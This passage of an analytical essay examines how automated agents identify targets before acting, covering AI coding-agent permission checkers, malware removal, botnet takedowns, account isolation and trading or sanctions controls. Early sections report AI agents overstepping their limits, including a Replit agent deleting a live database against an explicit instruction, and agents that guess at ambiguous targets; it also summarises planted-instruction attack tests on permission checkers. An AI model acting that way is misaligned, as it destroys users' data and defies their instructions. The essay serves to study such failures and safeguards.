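The error rate rises steeply when permitted and forbidden targets look alike. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling a user's old jobs while leaving similarly named ones alone. Its auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. They caution that this isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of 17%, which came from accidental overreach in everyday work.

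A later experiment suggests that much of the problem is that users leave out rules. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that the checkers in three products wrongly allowed 54% (Claude Code), 80% (Qwen Code) and 93% (OpenAI's Codex) of actions against targets outside the permitted set. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Nothing available to the checkers showed, for instance, that the agent was allowed to act on only one person's files.

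The experimenters then added a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and software component, in effect a target profile. On the same actions, the share that the checkers wrongly allowed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they did not attempt to act on a forbidden target in any of the 384 runs.

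More information about the targets helped only when the rule was also stated. When several models took the same test without the rule, the share of wrongly allowed actions was 58% with basic information and 59% after the experimenters added the results of earlier commands and each target's owner and status. With the rule stated, the same additions reduced the share from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a database belongs to Ana doesn't help if nobody has said whether Ana's databases are off limits. However, the experimenters took their complete and correct rules from the answer key, while a busy manager's rules would often be incomplete and incorrect.

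Another weakness in Codex was that low stakes overrode the question of whether the agent had the right target. Its checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even with the rule stated, the checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, and for 15 of them its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small.

### Is asking a person any safer?

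The last step of the procedure sends doubtful cases to a person, but people are poor at reviewing a stream of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study for Anthropic, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

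Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea that frequent prompts wear people down, which an earlier experiment with at most 18 prompts couldn't show. But the testers were working on an artificial project, and people might look harder at a request to delete their own database.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

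These results suggest that an agent should ask fewer questions and send each one to somebody who knows the answer. The owner of a database can say whether it is still in use, but the developer running the agent may only be guessing. The Patriot crew lacked independent evidence, so the agent should include some with its question, such as who last connected to the database and when.

### Agents that deleted the wrong data

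In 2026 a Cursor coding agent was reportedly working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The deletion disrupted the car rental businesses that relied on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss partly to an instruction that did not limit the agent to staging. A permission restricted to the identifiers of the staging databases would have prevented the deletion.

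In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent was developing against the same database that the live project used, so there was no separate test copy for a profile to identify. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Target identification was only part of this failure, because the agent also ignored Lemkin's clear instruction.

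In a smaller case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and deleted them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

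Ji, Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of guessing by writing 69 routine tasks, such as deleting a temporary file or restarting a service, and varying how clearly the instruction identified the target. Among runs in which the agent acted, it acted on the wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the exact target, and 75.1% of the time with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". The agents could usually carry out the task, but they picked a plausible target instead of asking which one the user meant.

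Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A company therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful when more is at stake. The experiment used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may guess less. The models also differed widely. In the same software, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

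### When the agent knows its target only from text

Phalanx measures a missile's speed and course by radar, but an agent built on a language model often identifies its target from text, such as a database's name, a code comment or an old support ticket. These descriptions may be wrong or out of date, or someone may have planted them. If a document falsely describes a live database as an abandoned test copy, an agent could delete the database while following its instructions exactly.

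The agent's own certainty is also a poor safeguard. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence.

Anthropic keeps most untrusted text away from Claude Code's checker by giving it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files, web pages and command results that the agent has read. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent mode. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data leaks, fraud and phishing, so the tests provide little evidence of how these systems handle false descriptions of something the agent has permission to delete.

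Withholding the text also withholds evidence about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and its owner may appear only in the result of an earlier search, which can also contain planted text. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that, with the rule stated, checkers that didn't receive earlier results wrongly allowed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% for those that did.

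Ordinary software can get around this by fetching a few facts from a source that outsiders can't write to. Claude Code already does this in one case. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the software looks up whether there are any and passes the result to the checker. The checker also blocks some forced deletions when it can't determine what they would delete, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path.

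The software would read each database's identifier, the account that created it and the time of the last connection from the server. Somebody who can only plant text can't change these records, though somebody who controls the server can. The agent could still read names, tickets and comments to find candidates for deletion, but it would need a match in the server's records to delete a database without asking.

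## Does the rule work for cyber defence?

An agent that deletes old databases mostly has to deal with misleading names and forgetful colleagues. An agent that defends a computer network also faces opponents, who try to look harmless and sometimes to make harmless things look dangerous. For more than thirty years, antivirus programs have removed files without asking first, so cyber defence has a longer record of standing permissions than most fields.

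Some targets in cyber defence, such as an exact copy of a known malicious file, resemble almost nothing else. Others, such as a request for help with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), look the same whether they come from an attacker or a defender.

### Exact copies of known malware

Antivirus software can recognise an exact copy of a known file by its hash, a number that a formula computes from every byte of the file. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used formula. If a file's hash is on a list of malware, the file is almost certainly identical to the one that somebody listed, though that file may have been listed by mistake.

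This could easily happen with PlugX, a spying program that spreads on USB sticks. The security company Sophos found that two files from one version, cefhelper.exe and avastsvc.exe, had the same hash, which meant they were the same file under two names. It was a genuine program from the antivirus maker Avast, and the attackers used it because it would load their malicious file, wsc.dll. If someone put every file in the kit on a malware list, security software would delete Avast's program from computers where it belonged. Listing only the attackers' own files avoids the problem.

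Exact copies of malware on a carefully compiled list meet the five conditions about as well as anything in software. Malware is a target by nature and doesn't suddenly become harmless. The software must leave a malware researcher's collection alone, but the researcher can exempt that folder. An attacker gains little by planting a copy, because deleting real malware harms nobody.

The list's weakness is false negatives, because an attacker can escape it by changing one byte. Antivirus companies therefore also write signatures, which are patterns that match a whole family of related files. Signatures catch more malware but are easier to misuse. In 2017 Christian Wressnegger and colleagues extracted signatures from four commercial antivirus products and showed how an attacker could plant matching fragments in someone's data, such as stored email, so that the victim's own antivirus software would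 delete it.

### The signature that matched Windows

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a signature that was too broad. The signature identified svchost.exe, a valid Windows XP system file, as malicious code, according to the US government notice *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (US-CERT, 2010). When McAfee's software tried to clean the file, computers crashed, restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

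McAfee had written the signature to catch a virus called Wecorl.a. Much malware poses as a Windows service, a background program that handles a job such as printing, and a file called svchost.exe runs many of the genuine services. BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that a signature for a fake service will therefore probably have to refer to svchost.exe. From the start, the malware that the signature was meant to catch was similar to the file it had to leave alone.

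Testing should have caught the mistake. According to Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, a McAfee engineer told a room of angry customers that a colleague had changed the test environment to match one client's computers and nobody had changed it back. The altered tests didn't show how the signature would affect Windows XP Service Pack 3.

McAfee said the update affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. But McAfee protected about 60 million business users, and some outsiders guessed that as many as 300,000 computers had failed. One security executive expected each repair to take half an hour of manual work. At that rate, repairing 300,000 computers would take 150,000 hours.

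People had to visit the computers because the mistake had also cut off their network connections. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the tool that companies used to distribute updates had spread the bad signature faster, but couldn't send the correction to machines that were offline.

An agent allowed to delete malware should therefore not be allowed to delete any file a computer needs to start or to receive a correction, even if the file matches a malware signature. McAfee planned a similar safeguard, a list of protected system files. Jason also describes how customers could try each update on a few machines before releasing it to the rest. This would have contained the damage in 2010, but the delay also leaves the other machines exposed to real malware for a few more hours.

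### Cleaning infected computers through a seized server

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The computers contact the criminals' servers for instructions, so anyone who takes over the right server can see which computers are infected and send them new instructions.

Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly through spam email, installed other malware such as ransomware on its victims' computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure in January 2021. Newman (2021), an FBI agent, explained in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* how the police recognised infected machines. Emotet tried to contact its servers about every fifteen minutes and encrypted its messages with keys that came inside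 the malware. A computer without Emotet lacked the server addresses and the keys, so it couldn't communicate successfully with the seized servers. The police identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide in this way, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

The police then replaced the malware on one server with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with ones the police controlled. It didn't collect the owners' documents or alter their other software, and it didn't remove any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had already installed. A computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server, and about 2,000 American computers had received it by 19 February. In April a module from the German federal police uninstalled Emotet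 itself, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021).

The operation against PlugX deleted the malware directly. One version of PlugX always contacted a single server, whose address its makers had written into the code. Researchers at the French company Sekoia gained control of that server in 2023 and reported that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* sets out how the FBI and the French police used it:

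1. An infected computer contacts the server.
2. The server asks for the computer's internet address, which indicates whether it is in the United States.
3. If it is, the server sends the self-delete command.
4. PlugX deletes the files it created and the settings that start it with Windows, then stops and removes itself.

The FBI tested the command beforehand and confirmed that it didn't affect legitimate files or functions. Nobody appears to have published an independent check. The operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025). The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. It told the owners through their internet providers.

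Each warrant resembled a standing permission for an agent. The judge approved one action, one way of recognising targets and a limit of 14 days, rather than approving the cleaning of each computer separately.

The method also makes a false positive almost harmless. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that PlugX's encryption was weak, so a prankster could probably make a clean computer imitate an infected one. But the server would reply with a command that only PlugX can carry out, so it would do nothing on a clean computer. A Phalanx gun's bullets, by contrast, damage whatever they hit.

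Infected USB sticks were harder to clean safely. Sekoia also developed a method that would run new code on each computer and clean any connected sticks. PlugX copies certain files to a hidden folder on the stick, so a mistake during cleaning might have destroyed somebody's documents. Ten countries took part in the wider clean-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that they mainly used the simpler self-delete command, sending 59,475 payloads to 5,539 internet addresses. Uncleaned sticks may since have reinfected some computers.

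Taking over or shutting down a control server needs more care than removing malware through it. Emotet's outermost servers were targets by use: most were web servers that the criminals had hacked, apparently without the owners knowing. If one also hosted a florist's website, shutting it down would take that website offline. The criminals rented and controlled the servers in the deeper layers themselves, and the police distributed their file through those servers.

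### The No-IP seizure

Microsoft's seizure of No-IP domains in 2014 went wrong because it affected far more than its targets. No-IP gives people a fixed name, called a hostname, for a computer whose internet address keeps changing. Criminals used some of these hostnames to control two families of malware. A federal court gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains, each of which contained many customers' hostnames. Boscovich (2014), in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, wrote that Microsoft would identify the known bad traffic and redirect it to its own servers. Microsoft had promised the judge that it would pass all other traffic on to No-IP.

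According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), Microsoft misconfigured its servers, so they failed to answer the usual billions of queries a day. Nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. One customer used the service for cameras in the home of an infirm mother. Microsoft had cited 22,000 hostnames as abusive. Even if it was right about all of them, only about 0.4% of the hostnames that stopped working were proper targets. EFF, an American digital rights group, called the seizure "99.6% overbroad".

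Microsoft had a list of individual hostnames, so identification wasn't the main problem. But it took over the whole domains that contained them, and its technical error then affected everyone using those domains. A standing permission should therefore limit how much an action can affect as well as what it can target. For example, an agent with permission to block a malicious hostname should not be able to redirect the whole domain that contains it.

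Having a human decide didn't prevent the error either. The judge heard only from Microsoft. No-IP, which knew its own customers, learned of the case too late to object. It later found that only a fraction of the 22,000 hostnames were still active. Microsoft acknowledged the technical error within days and said in the settlement that No-IP hadn't knowingly been involved with the malware.

### Devices that behave as if compromised

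An employee's laptop becomes a target only while an intruder controls it. Current security products may nevertheless cut it off without asking. Microsoft calls its version automatic attack disruption. The software combines alerts from devices, accounts, email and other services into a single incident, works out which devices and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them. Microsoft describes several ways of doing this:

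| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Makes other protected devices refuse to communicate with it |
| Isolate a device | Blocks nearly all traffic on the device itself, except to security services |
| Contain a user | Blocks the account's activity on protected devices, but leaves the account active |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account |

In August 2026 Microsoft published a case from QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which used mshta.exe, a genuine Windows program, to fetch more code. Two detectors raised alerts at 9:23:20. Microsoft's system decided to isolate the computer at 9:25:02 and finished 26 seconds later. Most of the 128 seconds therefore passed before the decision. Microsoft chose this case to promote its product, and nobody can know what the intruder would have done next, but the case shows how little time an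 analyst might have to approve each action.

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment decisions at 99% or higher, based on real customer data. It first runs new detectors in an audit mode and releases them gradually. The 99% is Microsoft's own figure, and trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) points out that the company hasn't published a false positive rate for the feature in everyday use. Even at 99% precision, one containment in a hundred could hit a healthy device or an innocent account. The mistakes could also be very unevenly spread, since a company whose staff test strange software all day might see far more of them than an accounting firm.

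For an ordinary laptop, 99% may be stricter than necessary. Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and leaving a compromised one connected costs $50,000 on average. On cost alone, isolating a laptop is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is compromised exceeds about 1%. But if the system were nearly always wrong, staff would soon demand that it be switched off. For a server that every employee needs, even 99% might be too low, because a wrong isolation could cost more than many attacks.

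The product's limits roughly reflect these harms. Automatic isolation covers only end users' workstations, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that it ends automatically after a set time. Microsoft uses narrower containment for critical machines such as domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, so that they can keep running. Customers can also exempt accounts, devices and addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection, but trackr.live recommends it for machines that must not be cut off by mistake even briefly, such as a tablet in an operating theatre.

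Security staff can undo every action, although they may have trouble reaching the device. According to trackr.live, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company's private network may lose its link to Microsoft's security service when the software isolates it. McAfee's customers had a similar problem.

Delay can cause mistakes too. If a laptop is offline when the system orders its isolation, the software retries for up to three days, and a technician might have cleaned the laptop by then. The ICRC's concern about the time between activating a weapon and its strike applies here. Checking the laptop again just before isolating it would help.

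Microsoft's system uses several specialised models rather than one general AI agent. Tests of AI agents in security have mostly measured how well they investigate. In ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft researchers and colleagues released in 2025, agents search the logs of simulated attacks to answer questions about what happened. The best model in the first round earned 37% of the available marks. Microsoft reported 56% for GPT-5 that October, and newer models probably do better.

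The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a 2025 study with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent that investigates security alerts. In the study, 148 analysts investigated alerts, and those who had the agent's help were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. These results support using agents to gather evidence. The study didn't measure how often an agent would disconnect a healthy device, which a company would need to know before letting the agent act alone.

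### An administrator's tool in an intruder's hands

Many intruders use no malware. They log in with a stolen password and use programs already on the computer, a practice known as living off the land. The security company CrowdStrike reported that 79% of its detections in 2024 involved no malware, up from 40% in 2019. Bitdefender, another security company, examined 700,000 incidents and reported in 2025 that 84% of the most serious ones involved built-in tools. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that intruders got in with stolen logins in 22% of the breaches it studied.

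CrowdStrike and Bitdefender sell protection against such attacks and draw on their own customers' data, so their figures may not describe attacks in general. The trend is plausible, though, because automatic removal of known malware gives intruders a reason to avoid using it. An agent that acted alone only on exact copies of known malware would make few mistakes, but it would miss most of these intrusions.

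The tools fail the first condition because they also have legitimate uses. Microsoft acknowledges that they "can appear identical in both legitimate and malicious use". For example, ntdsutil is a Windows program for maintaining the database that holds an organisation's logins. An intruder can steal everyone's password data by running the same command that an administrator uses to make a backup, and the resulting file can be the same too.

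In one attack that Microsoft describes, an intruder used an administrator's privileges to remotely schedule a task on a domain controller. The task ran ntdsutil, and the intruder soon deleted the task to leave fewer traces. Microsoft's software blocked the command and disabled the administrator's account. Scheduling a task remotely and running ntdsutil can both be routine administration, but the combination was unusual in that organisation's history.

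The computer's role also counted. Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that an alert on a critical server deserves more weight because such servers see less routine activity. This applies the fifth condition, because the same command is better evidence of an attack where innocent uses are rare. Microsoft reports that the approach stopped attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered it. But an administrator making an emergency backup for the first time in years would also look unusual, and could lose access when the company most needed the backup.

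A stolen login is harder still, because an employee and an intruder can use the same account at the same time, whereas soldiers who requisition a truck take it away from its owner. Even if the agent has correctly detected the intruder, disabling the account stops the employee too. To stop only the intruder, the agent has to target something smaller than the account, such as one login session on one device. It could end the suspicious session and require a fresh login with a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. Because a mistake would take only a minute of the employee's time, the agent could reasonably do this without human approval on much weaker evidence than it would need to disable the account.

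An attacker who understands the rule can also exploit it. They might stage suspicious activity under the security manager's login so that the agent locks the manager out just before the real attack begins. A cap on the number of accounts an agent may disable wouldn't prevent that, because the attacker needs only one account disabled. The company would have to exempt a few emergency accounts or make sure a person could restore them quickly.

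### Permission to attack

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers use many of the same tools and commands as criminals, and often only the owner's consent makes the testers' work legal. The law that the U.S. Department of Justice cited in the PlugX case punishes intentional damage "without authorization".

A defending agent can't tell from network traffic whether the company has agreed to be attacked as a test. The company could give it the testers' IP addresses and the dates of the test, but many companies keep tests secret from their defenders to see whether the defenders notice. An agent that contained the testers during a secret test would have made the right decision, even though nobody was really attacking.

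Consent can give an agent that carries out the tests a very clear target profile. The contract lists which systems the agent may attack, when it may attack them and which methods it may use. Software can check each address against that list before the agent connects, much as it can check a database's identifier against a log of what the agent created. AI agents have already acted on systems outside their test environments, so the surrounding software should enforce the list rather than rely on the agent to follow it.

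The list can still be wrong. In September 2019 police arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire at a county courthouse in Iowa. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test the building's security, but the courthouse belonged to the county, which hadn't agreed. The testers had written authorisation, and the dispute was over whether the people who signed it had the right to give it. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020.

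The same problem arises in software when a company's website runs on another firm's servers. A rented internet address can also pass to a new customer during the test. Somebody should therefore confirm who controls each address at the start, and the software should check again during the test.

### Requests for help with an exploit

An AI model asked for help with an exploit has to decide whether to help. An administrator may want working code to check that an update has closed a security flaw, while an intruder may want the same code to break in through that flaw. Both can send exactly the same request, so a larger model wouldn't necessarily be better at telling them apart.

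Some requests are clear enough for the model to refuse on its own. For example, a request for help encrypting a hospital's files and writing the ransom note is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. But a question about how a published flaw works could come from students, administrators and software developers as well as criminals. If the model refused all such questions, it would mostly turn away people with good reasons to ask.

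Doubtful requests between these extremes meet none of the conditions well. Whether they are proper targets depends on what the person will do with the answer, which the model can't observe. Their status can change, because an honest tester can use the same exploit on somebody else's system a month later. Malicious requests are easy to disguise, since anyone can type "I have permission to test this server". Honest requests probably far outnumber malicious ones, which makes false positives common.

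Asking a person works less well here than it does for databases, because the person asked would be the user who wants the exploit, who may be lying. A reviewer at the AI company would see the same text as the model and might know no more about the user.

Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals who verify their identity easier access to its models' cyber abilities. A verified identity is harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat, and it makes misuse riskier for the user. But it doesn't show that the user has permission to attack a particular system. To check that, the AI company could ask the user to place a code on the system, as website owners already do to obtain security certificates. This would prove that the user controls the system, but it wouldn't help a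 researcher who is studying a flaw in a product that thousands of companies use.

### How much an agent could do alone

The five conditions would rule out automatically isolating a laptop, because a compromised laptop is a target due to how it is being used, and its status can change within hours. The argument for allowing it is that isolating a laptop by mistake does little harm, and the harm is temporary.

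| Target class | Main weakness | What the agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of known malware | A bad entry on the list | Remove them, except for files the computer needs to start or to receive corrections |
| Control servers of a seized botnet | Some belong to innocent owners | Send infected computers a tested removal command under a time-limited legal order, but not seize a shared server or domain |
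| A device that behaves as if compromised | Its status can change, and independent error rates are missing | Isolate a workstation for a short time, but ask before cutting off a critical server |
| An administrator's tool or login that an intruder may be using | Legitimate and malicious use can look identical | End a suspicious session, but ask before disabling the account |
| Systems in an authorised security test | The wrong person may have consented | Test only the listed systems, by the agreed methods and within the agreed dates |
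| A request for help with an exploit | The user's intention is invisible | Refuse requests with no plausible innocent purpose, and seek outside evidence for risky ones that remain in doubt |

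## Does the rule work for payments, sanctions and trading?

Banks and brokers already let software refuse transactions without human approval. Some refusals depend only on a number, such as the size of an order, which a computer can compare with a limit without error. Others depend on what a customer knew or intended, and the bank may never find out whether its decision was right. Finance also has better records of mistakes than cyber defence, because regulators collect fraud figures and people who lose money go to court.

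### Orders above a fixed limit

A broker's software can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange in a second, so a fault can ruin the firm before anybody notices. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers with direct access to an exchange check orders before sending them. The SEC explained in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) that the checks should systematically limit a broker's financial exposure. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker must have controls designed to reject:

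- an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- an order whose price or size is outside set limits, judged alone or with others sent over a short period
- an order that appears to duplicate another.

Suppose a customer is allowed up to $10 million of outstanding orders and already has $9.5 million. A new order for $1 million breaks the limit, whatever else is true of the customer. The target profile and the target class are identical here, which is rare. But the limit is meant to catch mistakes and reckless trading, and a pension fund can have a good reason to place an unusually large order. Rejecting that order does little harm if somebody can raise the limit and resubmit the order, although the price may have changed by then.

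The limit also has to cover the right quantity. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A faulty update had left old code running on one server, and that code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. A limit on the size of each order would not have stopped the trades, because each was small. Knight had no automatic check that compared the running total of its trades with its capital. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the agency's market access rule.

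In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion by mistake. Fixed limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The automatic block was safer than asking the trader, because the trader could dismiss all 711 of the software's warnings at once and could see only the first 18 without scrolling. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million, partly because no limit rejected the whole basket.

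*Market Access Rule*, a 2026 report by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists mistakes firms still make with the checks. Some set unreasonable thresholds, exempt certain types of order from the price check or rely too much on outside vendors. A better model for recognising bad orders wouldn't fix these mistakes, because they come from how firms choose or apply limits.

### Tornado Cash and the listed address

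The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, lists cryptocurrency addresses as well as names. An address is a string of characters that identifies one account, so software can match it as exactly as a file's hash. An exchange can refuse any transfer to or from a listed address. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value in dollars, can also freeze an address by adding it to a blacklist in the token's program. Nobody can freeze ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in this way.

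In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, including 37 of its smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The federal appeals court ruling *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Fifth Circuit, 2024) describes how the service worked. A user paid a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool and received a password. Anyone with the password could later withdraw the same amount to a different address. Thousands of people used the pool, so an observer couldn't tell which withdrawal belonged to which deposit. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the US government accused the service of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group.

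Software could recognise the listed addresses without error, but everyone who used a pool shared its address. The Fifth Circuit noted that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to services like Tornado Cash in 2022 were tied to money laundering. If the same share applied to Tornado Cash and the proper targets were launderers, a block on all its users would have a precision of about 25% by value, although some of the remaining money may also have been illicit. One plaintiff used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

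The listing also let a prankster turn bystanders into targets. Within days, someone sent ether through Tornado Cash to more than 600 addresses, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds*. Nobody can refuse an incoming transfer on Ethereum, so the recipients now had a genuine record of dealing with a sanctioned service. Each transfer was 0.1 ether, the smallest amount the ether pools handled, so the prank took about 60 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, temporarily blocked some recipients from its website because its screening software had flagged them.

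Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* explained that the recipients technically had to report the money as blocked property and might need a licence to deal with it. In the answer reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ*, OFAC said that its rules did apply but that it would not prioritise enforcement. An official can use that discretion, but an agent that freezes every account linked to a listed address can't unless somebody has written it into the profile.

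Six users sued and won on appeal on 26 November 2024, for a reason unrelated to matching errors. The developers had given up control of at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools, so nobody could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. The law allowed OFAC to block the "property" of a foreign person, and the court held that such contracts didn't qualify. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury's explanation that the case raised "novel legal and policy issues". A bank's agent with an old copy of the list would still have identified the addresses correctly, but it would have been wrong to keep blocking them.

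A narrower permission would avoid most of this. The agent could block a customer's attempt to pay an address on the current list, since the customer chose to make the payment. It could refer unsolicited receipts to a person.

### Names that resemble a sanctioned person's

A name written in Arabic or Russian can have several English spellings, so sanctions software looks for similar names as well as identical ones. It calculates a similarity score, for example from the number of letters that must change to turn "Mohammed" into "Muhammad", and flags pairs above a threshold. Because many people share a name, an employee then compares the customer's date of birth, nationality and address with those on the list.

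True matches are extremely rare. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their trade group, reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, when the banks screened transfers and accounts. If the software flagged only one innocent name in 1,000, it would still produce about 2,500 false alarms for each true match.

Language models could greatly reduce that number. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more of the true matches. A 92% reduction would turn 2,500 false alarms into 200, which would be much less work to review but still wouldn't justify freezing accounts automatically. Allen and Hatfield expect cost and delay to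 limit the models, for now, to a second check in fast systems such as payments.

A simple extra fact, such as a date of birth, can help more than a better comparison of names. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report marked him as a possible match for someone on OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and Ramirez's date of birth didn't match. He led a class action for 8,185 people with similar alerts on their files. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages, because TransUnion hadn't sent the others' reports to businesses. An agent could reasonably pause a payment briefly while it looks up a date of birth, and leave the decision to freeze property to someone who has compared the records.

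### How many honest card payments does one fraud take with it?

When somebody pays by card, the bank's software has a fraction of a second to score the payment. It considers things like the amount, the shop, the device and how the customer usually spends. The bank approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores and may ask for more proof when the score falls in between.

According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments in person.

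Suppose a scoring system catches 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly declines 0.1% of honest ones. Those two rates are invented, but the base rates are the official ones. In a million payments, the results would be:

| Kind of card payment | Fraudulent | Frauds stopped | Honest payments declined | Honest payments declined per fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 154 | 123 | 1,000 | 8 |
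| Remote | 680 | 544 | 999 | 1.8 |
| In person | 30 | 24 | 1,000 | 42 |

The same software therefore wrongly stops over twenty times as many honest shoppers at the till as online for each fraud it stops. These ratios are probably too high, because the official figures count only frauds that went through, not attempts that banks had already blocked. If banks had blocked as many frauds as they missed, there would be twice as many for the software to catch, and the ratio for all payments would fall to about 4.

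Whether eight honest payments is too many depends on what each error costs. The average fraudulent card payment was €76. If an unnecessary decline costs €5 in annoyance and lost business, declining saves money as long as it blocks fewer than about 15 honest payments per fraud. By that standard the system does well online and badly in shops. The calculation ignores people such as the driver who can't buy petrol late at night, for whom the harm is far greater than €5.

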